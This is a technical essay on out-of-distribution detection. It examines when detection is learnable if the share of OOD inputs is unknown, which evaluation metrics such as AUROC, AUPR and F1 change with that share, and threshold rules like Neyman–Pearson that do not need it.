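These theorems give only a yes-or-no answer, and among problems where the answer is no, the effect of an unknown share can vary enormously. A detector's excess risk is its straight line minus the concave curve L, so it is largest at one of the two ends. In plain detection, where L is zero at both ends, the largest excess is the larger of the two error rates. For the two bell curves in the previous section, with means 2 apart, the threshold that minimizes this largest excess makes both error rates 15.9%. With means 4 apart, both are 2.3%, and with means 6 apart, about 0.1%. None of the three problems is learnable in the strong sense, but for most purposes an unknown share would hardly matter in the last one.

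### When an errorless detector exists

Garov and Chaudhuri prove in their Theorem 11 that in realizable problems, where the lowest risk is zero, detection is learnable with a known share if and only if it is learnable when the share can take any value. A share that is fixed but unknown lies between these two cases, so learnability in that case is equivalent to both.

One direction is trivial, since a learner can ignore a share that it knows. For the other, suppose an algorithm works at a known share α, and the goal is to bring both R_in and R_out below ε, which would bound the risk by ε at every share. If the algorithm finds a detector with risk at most η at share α, then

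(1 − α)·R_in ≤ η and α·R_out ≤ η

so R_in is at most η/(1 − α) and R_out at most η/α. Both are at most ε if the target is η = ε·min(α, 1 − α). The printed proof divides by min(α, 1 − α) where it should multiply. At a share of 1% and with ε = 0.05, the printed target would be a risk of 5, which every detector meets. The correct target is 0.0005, and with this repair the theorem holds.

At a known OOD share of 1%, the conversion requires the algorithm to reach a risk 100 times smaller than the error rates it is meant to guarantee, because a detector that misses every OOD input has a risk of only 0.01.

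Some learners avoid this problem by never using the share. In far-OOD detection, every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. The learner can therefore accept an input if it lies within τ of some training example and flag it otherwise. This detector never accepts an OOD input, so R_out is zero for any number of training examples, and its risk at any share is (1 − α)·R_in. More training examples cover more of the ID region, which lowers R_in.

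Garov and Chaudhuri bound the number of examples by covering the ID region with small cubes. If the region has diameter at most R and the inputs have d dimensions, fewer than M = (2√d·R/τ)^d cubes suffice. The learner needs an example in each cube that contains a non-negligible fraction of the ID data, and by their counting argument this takes about (M/ε)·ln(M/δ) examples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. When R is ten times τ, the bound on M is 800 in two dimensions and about 10¹⁸ in ten. The guarantee holds at every OOD share, but the bound is too large to be a useful sample-size estimate for images.

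They study several other assumptions under which ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Each makes the problem realizable, so if learning succeeds, it succeeds at every OOD share. Their table distinguishes uniform learning, where one sample size works for every domain in the space, from non-uniform learning, where the required sample size can depend on the domain.

| Assumption on ID and OOD data | Uniform learning | Non-uniform learning |
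|---|---|---|
| No overlap, nothing more | No | No |
| More than a known distance apart | Only with a bound on the size of the ID region | Yes |
| No overlap, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Only with a bound on the size of the ID region | Yes |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID density | No | Yes |

"Smooth" here means that the density cannot change faster than a known rate (Hölder continuity). This keeps most of one distribution's probability away from the other, so it has much the same effect as a gap between them.

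Without realizability, the equivalence no longer holds. The detectors that come close to the lowest risk at one share can be entirely different from those that do so at another, so a learner that isn't given the share has to guess which to choose. Providing the share can therefore make overlapping data learnable. In the two-point example, a learner can accept b when given α = 5% and flag b when given α = 50%, with zero excess risk in both cases. The learner only needs to be given whether α is above or below 1/11.

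For a learner trained only on ID data, it makes no difference whether an unknown share is constant or drifts.

### Not knowing where OOD inputs will fall

In Theorem 2 the learner in effect knows P_out. A real designer does not, and not knowing P_out can prevent learning even if ID and OOD data never overlap and the OOD share is known.

Garov and Chaudhuri demonstrate this with a "no free lunch" theorem. Take 3,000 possible inputs and choose 2,000 of them at random. ID data are spread evenly over those 2,000 and OOD data evenly over the other 1,000. A learner that sees 1,000 ID examples can rule out at most 1,000 inputs as OOD. That leaves at least 1,000 unseen ID inputs and 1,000 OOD inputs, with nothing to tell them apart. If the learner accepts all unseen inputs, it misses every OOD input and its risk is α. If it flags them all, it rejects at least half of the ID data and its risk is at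 least (1 − α)/2. Averaged over the random choice, no strategy can achieve an expected risk below

min(α, (1 − α)/2)

A larger sample doesn't help, because the same construction works with more points. The theorem requires a rich domain space. Such a space has arbitrarily large sets of points that can be divided between ID and OOD in every possible way, and the probability on each side can be distributed among its points in any way.

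At a share of 10.3%, the bound is 0.103, which equals the risk of using no detector. At 72%, it is 0.14, half the risk of flagging everything. Yet each way of dividing the points has a detector that makes no errors, so L(α) is zero at every share and the linear condition holds. The learner fails because it cannot identify which of these detectors is the right one, not because the share is unknown.

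Their second lower bound, α·(1 − α), applies even if the learner can decide when to stop drawing examples. ID data are spread evenly over an interval, except possibly for a tiny gap, and all OOD inputs fall on one point inside the gap. The gap can be so narrow that the learner is unlikely to detect it. To be safe, the learner would have to flag every point in the interval, since any of them could lie in such a gap. At an OOD share of 50%, the risk is therefore at least 25% on some domain, even though ID and OOD inputs never overlap.

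Fang and colleagues had earlier shown that the set of available detectors, H, can itself make OOD detection unlearnable. Their Theorem 5 proves this for the space of all domains without overlap, assuming that each input is flagged by at least one detector in H, that detectors can accept arbitrarily many inputs, and that H has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors in H can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. It is finite for most neural networks of fixed size.

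Part of the proof pairs one ID distribution with several OOD distributions, each concentrated on a single point. For each point, H contains a detector that flags it. But the ID sample is the same in every case, so the learner would need one detector that flags all the points, and H contains no such detector.

A richer class of detectors would remove that difficulty. Garov and Chaudhuri's bounds allow every conceivable detector, so richer detectors cannot escape them.

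*GradPCA* (2025), a paper on a detection method for neural networks, gives a short argument that for any fixed detector and ID distribution, some OOD distribution makes the detector no better than random guessing when ID and OOD inputs are equally common. If the detector accepts any inputs, the OOD inputs can all fall in the region it accepts, so it misses every one. This result is weaker than the lower bounds above because the OOD distribution can be chosen after the detector and may overlap with the ID distribution.

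The compatibility condition covers the case where both the OOD share and the OOD distribution are unknown. Domains in the space belong to the same group if they have the same ID distribution. For each group and every ε > 0, H must contain a single detector that is within ε of the lowest R_in and within ε of the lowest R_out for every domain in the group. When a group contains only one OOD distribution, this requirement is equivalent to the linear condition.

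The linear condition can hold even when compatibility fails. Suppose ID inputs are always a, and OOD inputs are either always b or always c. If H consists of two detectors, one that flags only b and one that flags only c, then each OOD distribution has a detector that makes no errors, and the linear condition holds for both. Compatibility fails because neither detector works for both distributions and the ID sample does not indicate which to use. Adding a detector that flags both b and c restores compatibility.

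Theorem 11 of Fang and colleagues (a different result from Garov and Chaudhuri's Theorem 11) shows that compatibility is necessary and sufficient if the space contains finitely many ID distributions and the inputs are bounded. With a large enough sample, the learner identifies which ID distribution is present and outputs the detector that suits the whole group. The excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

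Fang and colleagues argue that this case is realistic because designers only have finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. That seems too optimistic, because the theorem requires a finite list of possible distributions known in advance, and a hospital collecting new skin photographs has no such list. Its dataset is a sample from a distribution that may not resemble any earlier one.

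They also conjectured that a pair-by-pair version of the condition would be enough if H was learnable in the ordinary supervised sense. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with the narrow-gap construction and a class of detectors with VC dimension 1.

The narrow gap cannot occur if there is a limit on how tightly inputs can cluster. Fang and colleagues consider spaces in which an equal mixture of ID and OOD data has a density between fixed positive bounds. For standard neural-network detectors and a single ID class, they show that learnability, the linear condition, compatibility and realizability are equivalent in such spaces, under some technical conditions. In this setting, a detector is best at every share exactly when it makes no errors.

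### Is "every share" too strict?

The proof of Theorem 2 relies on the two extreme shares. At α = 0 the best detector never raises a false alarm, and at α = 1 it never misses an OOD input. Hardly anyone would deploy a detector for a stream with no OOD inputs or only OOD inputs, and the shares counted by hand in deployment range from 1.3% to 72%.

The concavity argument works equally well on a narrower range. One detector can be near-best at every share between α₁ and α₂ if and only if L is straight between those two points. In the two-point example, any range that stays on one side of 1/11 passes this test. For overlapping bell curves no range passes it exactly, because every change in the share moves the best threshold. But the unavoidable loss falls quickly as the range narrows. With means 2 apart, the single threshold that keeps the largest excess risk as low as possible performs as follows:

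| Range of possible shares | Threshold | Largest excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 1.00 | 15.9 percentage points |
| 1.3% to 72% | 1.36 | about 7.7 points |
| 5% to 20% | 2.00 | about 0.6 points |

Rough knowledge of the share therefore helps a lot. An operator who is confident that between 5% and 20% of inputs will be OOD loses little by fixing the threshold in advance, even though the problem is not learnable in the strong sense. Requiring a detector to be best at every share is reasonable if an attacker controls the stream or the designer has no idea where the detector will be used, but it seems too strict for a system with some operating history.

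Theoretical work since 2022 has mostly found other ways to relax the demand that one detector be best at every OOD share. The doctoral thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) surveys OOD theory and lists later studies on how unlabelled data and ID labels affect detection, which are different questions. Garov and Chaudhuri drop the demand by assuming in their definitions that the share is known exactly, so they give no guarantee when it is known only to lie in a range such as 5% to 20%.

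They also suggest that future theory could let the learner estimate the share from a batch of test inputs. Another option is to judge learners by their average risk over possible domains, since nobody deliberately picks the worst case in an ordinary benchmark. If only the share varies, averaging makes the problem easy, because risk is linear in α and the average risk of a fixed detector therefore depends only on the mean share. Suppose half of all deployments have a share of 1.3% and half have 10.3%. The mean is 5.8%, below 1/11, so the best single choice in the two-point example is to accept b. The deployments at 10.3% then have an excess risk of about 1.3 percentage points. An average-case guarantee permits this, and it would also permit much larger losses in deployments that are rare enough.

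A more radical option is to change what counts as an error. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that it makes little sense to guess the source of an input that both distributions produce, because a deterministic classifier treats identical inputs identically. They suggest requiring the accepted inputs, taken as a group, to be distributed like ID data. Which detectors meet this requirement still depends on the OOD share. In the two-point example, a detector that accepts every a would have to accept b about 66% of the time at a share of 5%, and 9% at a share of 50%.

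*GradPCA* proposes flagging an input if and only if it lies outside the region where ID data can occur, a goal that does not depend on the OOD share. The paper defines ID data as the inputs that the model can classify correctly, so anything outside the region is beyond the model's competence. In the two-point example, the detector should then accept b at every share, even at 72%, where doing so misses every OOD input. That is acceptable if an OOD input that looks exactly like an ID one can safely receive the same answer, but not for a rare skin disease that looks identical to a common one in a photograph and needs different treatment.

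## Which evaluation metrics change with the OOD share

Suppose detector A rejects 1% of ID inputs and misses 40% of OOD inputs, while detector B rejects 5% and misses 10%. Their risks are

A: 0.01·(1 − π) + 0.40·π

B: 0.05·(1 − π) + 0.10·π

The two detectors have equal risk at π = 0.04/0.34, or about 11.8%. A has the lower risk below that share, and B has the lower risk above it. At the Reddit forum's share of 1.3%, A's risk is 1.5% and B's is 5.1%. At the gaming chatbot's share of 72%, A's risk is 29.1% and B's is 8.6%. Risk measured at one OOD share therefore ranks the two detectors only for that share.

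### Separate and pooled metrics

A metric's denominator usually shows whether the metric depends on the OOD share. The ID rejection rate divides by the number of ID inputs and the OOD miss rate by the number of OOD inputs, so the share does not affect them. Accuracy divides by all inputs and precision by all flagged inputs. These totals combine ID and OOD inputs, so both metrics usually change with the share.

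| Metric | What it measures | Changes with the share? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, accuracy | Mistakes or correct decisions among all inputs | Yes |
| Precision | Fraction of flagged inputs that are OOD | Yes |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and the fraction of OOD inputs caught (recall) | Yes |
| AUPR | Area under the precision-recall curve, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall | Yes |
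| Risk-coverage area | Average loss on accepted inputs, as the system accepts from none to all | Yes |
| ID rejection rate | Fraction of ID inputs flagged | No |
| FPR@95 | OOD miss rate when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs | No |
| AUROC | Probability that the score ranks a random ID and a random OOD input correctly, with ties worth half | No |
| OSCR | Classification accuracy on accepted ID inputs, traded off against the OOD miss rate | No |

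FPR@95 has two definitions. The table uses the one from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which treats ID inputs as the positive class. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the ID rejection rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. Neither version depends on the OOD share, but only the first lets a designer set the threshold without OOD examples.

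### Precision when OOD inputs are rare

An operator who reviews flagged inputs by hand cares about precision, because it determines how much of the reviewing is wasted. The odds that a flag is right are

[π/(1 − π)]·(1 − R_out)/R_in

A detector that flags 80% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs is 16 times as likely to flag an OOD input as an ID one. If the two kinds of input are equally common, it makes 16 correct flags for every false one. That falls to 16 correct flags for every 99 false ones when only 1% of inputs are OOD.

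| OOD share | Flags that are right | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 10.3% | 65% | 0.72 | 93.5% | 89.7% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 | 94.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The detector is the same in every row. Accuracy rises as the flags become less reliable, because ID inputs make up a growing share of the stream and the detector classifies 95% of them correctly.

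Precision changes with the share but always ranks two fixed detectors in the same order, because the share multiplies the odds of both by the same factor. For A and B above, the second factor is 60 and 18, so A's flags are more reliable at every share, even at 72%, where its risk is more than three times B's. The ranking by F1 does reverse, at a share of about 6.5%, whereas the ranking by risk reverses at 11.8%. At the teledermatology share of 10.3%, A therefore has the lower risk and B the higher F1. To decide which detector is better, the evaluator needs both the share and a metric that reflects how serious each type of error is.

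AUPR is harder to interpret because its baseline changes with the OOD share. When OOD is the positive class, a random score has a precision of π at every threshold, so its AUPR is π. For the two bell curves used earlier, with means 2 apart, the AUPR is about 0.92 at an OOD share of 50%, 0.67 at 10.3% and 0.27 at 1%, while the AUROC stays at 0.92. In the three-class artificial problem of Franc and colleagues, the score that uses only conditional risk has an AUROC of 0.76 and an AUPR of 0.92. The AUPR looks excellent partly because ID inputs are the positive class there and make up 75% of the data, so a random score would already reach 0.75.

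The risk-coverage area also has a moving baseline. Suppose a system classifies every ID input correctly and ranks every OOD input as more suspicious than any ID input. It still has to accept OOD inputs once it accepts more than a fraction 1 − π of the stream. If each of those costs 1, the area is

π + (1 − π)·ln(1 − π)

which is 0.153 at a share of 50% and 0.005 at 10%. An area of 0.15 would be perfect on the first test set and poor on the second. Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area so that the best possible ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1. This removes the moving baseline, but the values between 0 and 1 can still change with the mix.

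### How benchmarks fix the share

In most benchmarks, the OOD share is a by-product of the sizes of the datasets that the organisers combined. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares 45,000 test images from ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, with several OOD collections in turn. It gives the sizes of two of these collections, and *In or Out?* (2023) gives the original sizes of two more. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses the same framework for three medical benchmarks, which cover tissue slides (MIDOG), keyhole surgery (PhaKIR) and brain scans (OASIS-3). Their averages include images of known classes taken under different conditions, such as with another scanner.

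| Comparison | ID inputs | OOD inputs | OOD share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet against SSB-hard | 45,000 | 49,000 | 52% |
| ImageNet against OpenImage-O | 45,000 | 15,869 | 26% |
| ImageNet against iNaturalist | 45,000 | 10,000 | 18% |
| ImageNet against NINCO | 45,000 | 5,879 | 12% |
| MIDOG, average | 251 | 6,110 | 96% |
| PhaKIR, average | 427 | 25,350 | 98% |
| OASIS-3, average | 181 | 595 | 77% |

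The OOD shares differ enough to cause the reversal described at the start of this section. If each detector's error rates were the same on both OOD collections, detector A would have a slightly lower risk on NINCO (share 11.6%) and detector B a much lower risk on SSB-hard. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by reporting AUROC and FPR@95, but their third metric, AUPR, changes with the collection's size.

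Gutbrod and colleagues explain that a large surplus of OOD samples lowers AUPR when ID is the positive class and raises it when OOD is. They report the harmonic mean of the two AUPRs as a single balanced figure, but this mean still changes with the OOD share, π. For a random score, the two AUPRs are 1 − π and π, so their harmonic mean is 2π(1 − π). That is 0.50 with equal numbers of ID and OOD samples, 0.36 at the average OASIS-3 share and 0.03 at the average PhaKIR share.

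The OOD share also varies within one benchmark. The OASIS-3 comparison with abdominal scans has about 18 OOD scans and 181 ID scans, an OOD share of 9%. The comparison with CT scans of the head has about 1,325 OOD scans, a share of 88%. With OOD as the positive class, a random score would have an AUPR of 0.09 in the first comparison and 0.88 in the second.

Franc and colleagues chose metrics that do not depend on the OOD share because they considered the shares in their benchmark data, often above 50%, unrealistically high. Their judgment seems right for the medical deployments where people counted the OOD inputs by hand, but two of the three chatbots also had OOD shares above 50%.

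Other researchers set the share to one half on purpose. The main test set of Narasimhan and colleagues, who report the risk-coverage area, has equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) defines OOD detection as separating the two kinds in a balanced mixture. The balance is harmless there because the paper measures AUROC, which does not depend on the share. The choice matters more in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), where ID examples can greatly outnumber OOD ones. The evaluation keeps the OOD test set fixed, repeatedly draws an ID subset of the same size, and reports accuracy, F1 and precision along with AUROC. This keeps the ID examples from dominating the accuracy, but the precision then applies only to a stream that is half OOD. By the odds formula, a precision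 of 94% on balanced data becomes 14% at an OOD share of 1%.

Liang and colleagues put the assumption into a metric. Their paper introduced ODIN, a widely used detection method, and measured its "detection error" as

0.5·R_in + 0.5·R_out

at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. They state that this assumes equal numbers of both kinds. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped images from a collection called TinyImageNet, ODIN lowered the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3% and the detection error from 19.9% to 4.7%. With the same error rates and an OOD share of 1%, the risk would fall only from 5.3% to 5.0%. Both figures are worse than the 1% risk of accepting everything.

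FPR@95 does not depend on the OOD share, but its threshold suits some shares better than others. The threshold flags 5% of ID inputs, so when 1% of inputs are OOD, only 17% of flags are correct, even if the detector catches every OOD input.

### Detectors that learn from the test stream

AUROC and the two error rates are independent of the OOD share only if the detector stays the same when the share changes. Some recent detectors adjust themselves to the inputs they receive in use, so all of their metrics can change with the share.

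*TINS* (2026) presents such a method and tests it on seven mixes of ID and OOD data. The OOD set always has 10,000 photographs of scenes, while the ID set ranges from 200 to 500,000 ImageNet images.

| OOD share | FPR@95 of the method |
|---|---|
| 98% | 2.25% |
| 50% | 2.47% |
| 9% | 3.48% |
| 2% | 12.22% |

The paper concludes that the method is robust to the composition of the test set because it beats the strongest competitor at every mix. The competitor's FPR@95 rises from 3.80% to 15.66% between the same extremes. But the method's miss rate is about five times as high at a share of 2% as at 50%, and hand counts in medical imaging found low shares. The share may not be the only cause, since the streams with a low share are also far longer. At a share of 50%, only ten of the 200 ID images lie beyond the 95% threshold, so that estimate is noisy.

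*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies classifiers that update themselves on batches of test inputs, some of which are OOD. Earlier benchmarks for this task fixed the OOD share of every batch at 50%. The paper varies the share, finds that classification accuracy and OOD detection are both highly sensitive to it, and calls robustness to it an open challenge. For detectors of this kind, a single test at 50% therefore gives little information about performance at 5%, whichever metric the evaluator uses.

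### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is an appealing metric for a fixed detector because it needs no estimate of π, a random score gets 0.5 on every test set, and the likelihood ratio maximises it, as Paplhám and colleagues note. Its main limitation is that it ignores the choice of threshold. For the bell curves 2 apart, a badly chosen threshold raised the risk at a share of 1% almost 17-fold, while the AUROC stays at 0.92. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise the field for giving the threshold so little attention. They propose a metric that penalises poor separation between ID and OOD scores, which AUROC cannot do because it uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

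AUROC can also bring back the assumption of equal halves. If a detector outputs only "accept" or "flag", all the accepted inputs are tied, as are all the flagged ones, and the AUROC works out to

1 − (R_in + R_out)/2

Balanced accuracy is the detector's accuracy at an OOD share of 50%. It is 0.795 for detector A and 0.925 for detector B, so B ranks first, although A has the lower risk at every OOD share below 11.8%.

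A detector with a graded score raises a subtler problem, which the statistician David Hand described in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009). Hand showed that AUROC amounts to an average of the lowest achievable losses over a range of misclassification costs, and that the weight on each cost depends on the classifier. Since costs and shares are interchangeable in the decision, the argument carries over to an unknown share:

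1. Draw one input at random from an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and use its score t as the threshold.
2. If the score orders inputs by their likelihood ratio, this threshold is the best one at exactly one share, α = f_in(t)/(f_in(t) + f_out(t)), where f_in and f_out are the densities of the ID and OOD scores.
3. Record the risk at that share, (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out.
4. Average over all draws. The density of t is (f_in + f_out)/2, which cancels the denominator of α and leaves the integral of ½·(f_out·R_in + f_in·R_out). Each of the two terms integrates to half of 1 − AUROC.

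One minus the AUROC is therefore a weighted average of the lowest risk achievable at each OOD share π, and the weights depend on the score distributions. If the scores follow two bell curves with means 2 standard deviations apart, shares between 10% and 90% get about 52% of the weight. At 4 standard deviations apart, they get only about 7%, so comparing the two AUROCs means comparing averages over different assumptions about π. Hand's H measure instead uses one fixed distribution of misclassification costs for all classifiers.

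Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011). They drop Hand's premise that the operator picks the best threshold for each cost. Suppose instead that the operator flags the most suspicious k% of inputs, with every k from 0 to 100 equally likely. With equal costs, the average risk is then

½ − π(1 − π)·(2·AUROC − 1)

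The distribution of k is the same for every detector, so Hand's objection no longer applies. At any given OOD share, the detector with the higher AUROC has the lower average risk.

Both derivations are correct, and the disagreement is about how people set thresholds. Hand's operator knows the costs and the OOD share and adapts the threshold to them, while the operator in the reply ignores both and flags half of all inputs on average. At a share of 1%, even a perfect score lowers the second operator's average risk only from 0.500 to 0.490. Neither description fits people who deploy OOD detectors, who usually fix one threshold without knowing the share π. AUROC seems useful for screening out weak scores, but much less useful for choosing between two good detectors whose ROC curves cross.

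AUROC also doesn't measure how well the classifier labels ID data. In one of Franc and colleagues' tests, with handwritten digits as ID data and letters as OOD data, AUROC and OSCR ranked six methods in opposite orders, apart from ties. The method with the highest AUROC, 0.983, had the lowest OSCR, 0.990, and the one with the lowest AUROC, 0.936, had the highest OSCR, 0.996. Neither metric depends on the OOD share π, so knowing it would not resolve the conflict.

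### Learnability under AUROC

In the AUROC version of Fang and colleagues' theory, the learner ranks inputs and must come close to the highest AUROC that any available ranking achieves. They prove that adding every possible OOD share to a domain space does not change whether the problem is learnable, because AUROC depends only on the ID and OOD distributions.

AUROC depends on the mix of sources within the OOD data, much as risk depends on π. For a fixed ranking, the AUROC against a mixture of two OOD sources is the average of the AUROCs against each, weighted by their shares of the mixture. These weights cannot be estimated from ID data alone. By the same reasoning as for risk, learnability therefore requires the best achievable AUROC to vary linearly with the weights, which Fang and colleagues call the linear condition under AUC.

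The best achievable AUROC does not always change linearly with the mix of OOD sources. Suppose ID inputs are *a* or *b* with equal probability, one OOD source always produces *a*, and another always produces *b*. Against the first source, ranking *a* as more suspicious gives an AUROC of 0.75, since half of the comparisons are correct and half are ties. Against the second, the opposite ranking also gives 0.75. If the two sources are equally common, linearity would require a best AUROC of 0.75, but OOD inputs then have the same distribution as ID inputs, so no ranking does better than 0.5. A learner that ranks *a* as more suspicious gets 0.75 against the first source and 0.25 against the second, and it cannot tell from the ID sample which source it will be tested on.

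Theorem 6 generalises this. If two of the available rankings order some pair of inputs in opposite ways, no learner can have a guarantee that holds for all distributions. Theorem 7 extends the impossibility to ID and OOD data that never overlap. It assumes that for every input, some available ranking places that input alone at the suspicious end, that the comparisons these rankings can make have a finite VC dimension d, and that there are at least (28d + 14)·ln(14d + 7) possible inputs. For d = 10 that is about 1,470 inputs, vastly fewer than the number of possible images. With finitely many inputs and no overlap, the same kind of ranking class makes the problem learnable exactly when each domain has an available ranking that is perfect for it.

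The mix of OOD sources can change which detector ranks higher. On the surgical benchmark of Gutbrod and colleagues, ViM has an average AUROC of 81.1% on near-OOD data, such as similar operations with different instruments, and 55.3% on far-OOD data. ODIN has 41.8% on near-OOD data and 71.8% on far-OOD data. Because AUROC averages over sources, ODIN would rank above ViM if near-OOD images made up less than about 30% of the OOD data, and below it otherwise. The ranking reverses as it did for detectors A and B, even though AUROC does not depend on π. Such reversals do not happen everywhere. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 test images by near-OOD and by far-OOD detection, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92.

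### Showing performance over a range of shares

Drummond and Holte's *Cost curves* (2006) introduced a graph that shows the dependence on π directly. With equal costs, the horizontal axis is the share π and the vertical axis is the risk. As shown earlier, each fixed detector is then a straight line from its ID rejection rate at π = 0 to its OOD miss rate at π = 1. Two baseline lines show the risk of accepting everything and of flagging everything. The lowest line at each share is the best available choice, which gives the following ranges for detectors A and B.

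| OOD share | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6% | Accept everything |
| 1.6% to 11.8% | Detector A |
| 11.8% to 90.5% | Detector B |
| Above 90.5% | Flag everything |

The graph shows what AUROC and a single risk figure both omit. At the Reddit forum's OOD share of 1.3%, neither detector is worth using when both types of error are weighted equally. An operator who knows only that the share lies between 20% and 70% can choose detector B without estimating the share more precisely.

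If the two mistakes have different costs, Drummond and Holte replace π on the horizontal axis with

π·c_out/[π·c_out + (1 − π)·c_in]

When a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, a share of 1% corresponds to 0.17 on this axis, where B is best. If a detector has an adjustable threshold, each threshold gives one line, and the lower edge of all the lines shows the risk at each share with the best threshold. Flach and colleagues point out that the area under this edge is a simple alternative to Hand's H measure. It weights all positions on the axis equally for every detector. An evaluator who knows something about the deployment could instead average over a narrower range, such as 1% to 20%.

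If a paper reports both error rates at a stated threshold, readers can draw the line themselves and calculate the risk, precision or F1 at any OOD share. Uncertainty in either error rate makes the line uncertain too. With 18 abdominal scans as OOD data, one extra miss raises the measured miss rate by almost 6 percentage points and changes the slope of the line.

The line is straight only if both error rates stay the same as the share changes. The error rates of a detector that learns from its input stream change with the share, so the evaluator has to plot its curve from separate tests at several shares, as in *TINS*. A change in the mix of OOD sources moves the right-hand end of the line, which the evaluator can show by drawing separate lines for near-OOD and far-OOD data.

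## Decision rules that do not need the OOD share

The lowest-risk rule flags an input when its likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − π)/π, so it requires a value for π. Several other rules set the cutoff without π. The table lists four of them and what each guarantees at every OOD share.

| Rule | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman–Pearson | Held-out ID scores | A cap on the ID rejection rate | The OOD miss rate |
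| Bounded error rates | Labelled ID inputs and examples of OOD inputs | A cap on both error rates, if any detector can meet both | The risk at any particular share |
| Minimax | ID and OOD scores | A ceiling on the risk | How far the risk is above the lowest achievable |
| False discovery rate control | Held-out ID scores and a batch of test inputs | A cap on the expected fraction of flagged inputs that are ID | How many OOD inputs it catches |

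### Capping the ID rejection rate

The Neyman–Pearson rule caps the ID rejection rate at γ and, among detectors that meet this limit, picks the one with the lowest OOD miss rate. Neither error rate depends on π, so neither does the rule. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025) gives the classical solution: flag x when g(x) ≥ λ, with λ chosen so that the ID rejection rate is exactly γ. This rule ranks inputs in the same order as the lowest-risk rule and differs only in the cutoff.

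In the earlier example with two bell curves, N(0,1) for ID scores and N(2,1) for OOD scores, capping the false-alarm rate at 5% puts the threshold at 1.645 and misses about 36% of OOD inputs. The likelihood ratio at that threshold is 3.63. The lowest-risk rule has the same threshold when (1 − π)/π = 3.63, or π ≈ 0.22. An operator who uses the customary 95% acceptance rate for ID inputs therefore decides as if 22% of inputs were OOD and both mistakes were equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the same threshold is best when about 2.7% of inputs are OOD.

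The implied share also depends on the quality of the score. With means 4 apart, the likelihood ratio at 1.645 is only 0.24, and the implied share is 81%. At a true share of 1%, the detector has a risk of 5.0%, nearly all of it from false alarms, although 0.28% is achievable. A better score would allow far fewer false alarms, but the fixed cap keeps them at 5% of ID inputs.

The cap still helps an operator budget staff time for false alarms, because their expected number in 10,000 inputs never exceeds 500, whatever the OOD share π. The time needed for correct flags does depend on π.

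### Setting the threshold from held-out ID scores

A designer who does not know the ID score distribution might hold out some ID inputs and choose the threshold that 5% of their scores exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this on 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, drawn from the same two bell curves with the two classes equally likely. The true rejection rate for ID inputs stayed below 5% in only about half of the datasets, because a threshold estimated from a sample is too low about as often as it is too high. Using cross-validation to choose the threshold did no better.

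Their remedy is to choose a slightly higher threshold:

1. Sort the n held-out ID scores and consider the k-th smallest as the threshold.
2. This threshold is too low only if at least k of the n scores fall below the true (1 − γ) quantile. For continuous scores, the probability of that is the sum of C(n, j)·(1 − γ)^j·γ^(n−j) over j from k to n.
3. Take the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ, the accepted chance of breaking the cap.

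With 1,000 held-out scores and γ = δ = 5%, the threshold is the 962nd smallest score, so 38 scores lie above it instead of 50. In the bell-curve example, this raises the typical OOD miss rate from 36% to about 41%. If n is too small, even the highest score is too low a threshold, because the probability in step 2 is then (1 − γ)^n, which exceeds δ. With δ = 5%, a 5% cap needs at least 59 held-out inputs and a 1% cap needs 299. With only 59 inputs and a 5% cap, the threshold is the highest score, and the detector in the bell-curve example typically misses around 60% of OOD inputs.

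The guarantee holds for any score and any OOD distribution, provided the held-out inputs were not used in training. It also assumes that ID inputs in deployment follow the same distribution as the held-out ones, so a change in the mix of ID classes can invalidate it. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) bounds the errors when both distributions change, using a learner that seeks detectors with low error on samples from both the old and the new setting. A designer with no OOD examples cannot use such a learner.

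Choosing the score is harder than choosing the threshold. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, studied how fast a learner can approach the lowest OOD miss rate under the cap when it knows the ID distribution and has n examples of OOD inputs. The rate depends on whether the class of available detectors "separates three points", meaning that it contains two detectors that both accept some input and each flag an input that the other accepts. If so, the worst-case excess miss rate shrinks only as √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The learner has to estimate which of two regions contains more of the OOD data, and the sampling error of this comparison is of order 1/√n.

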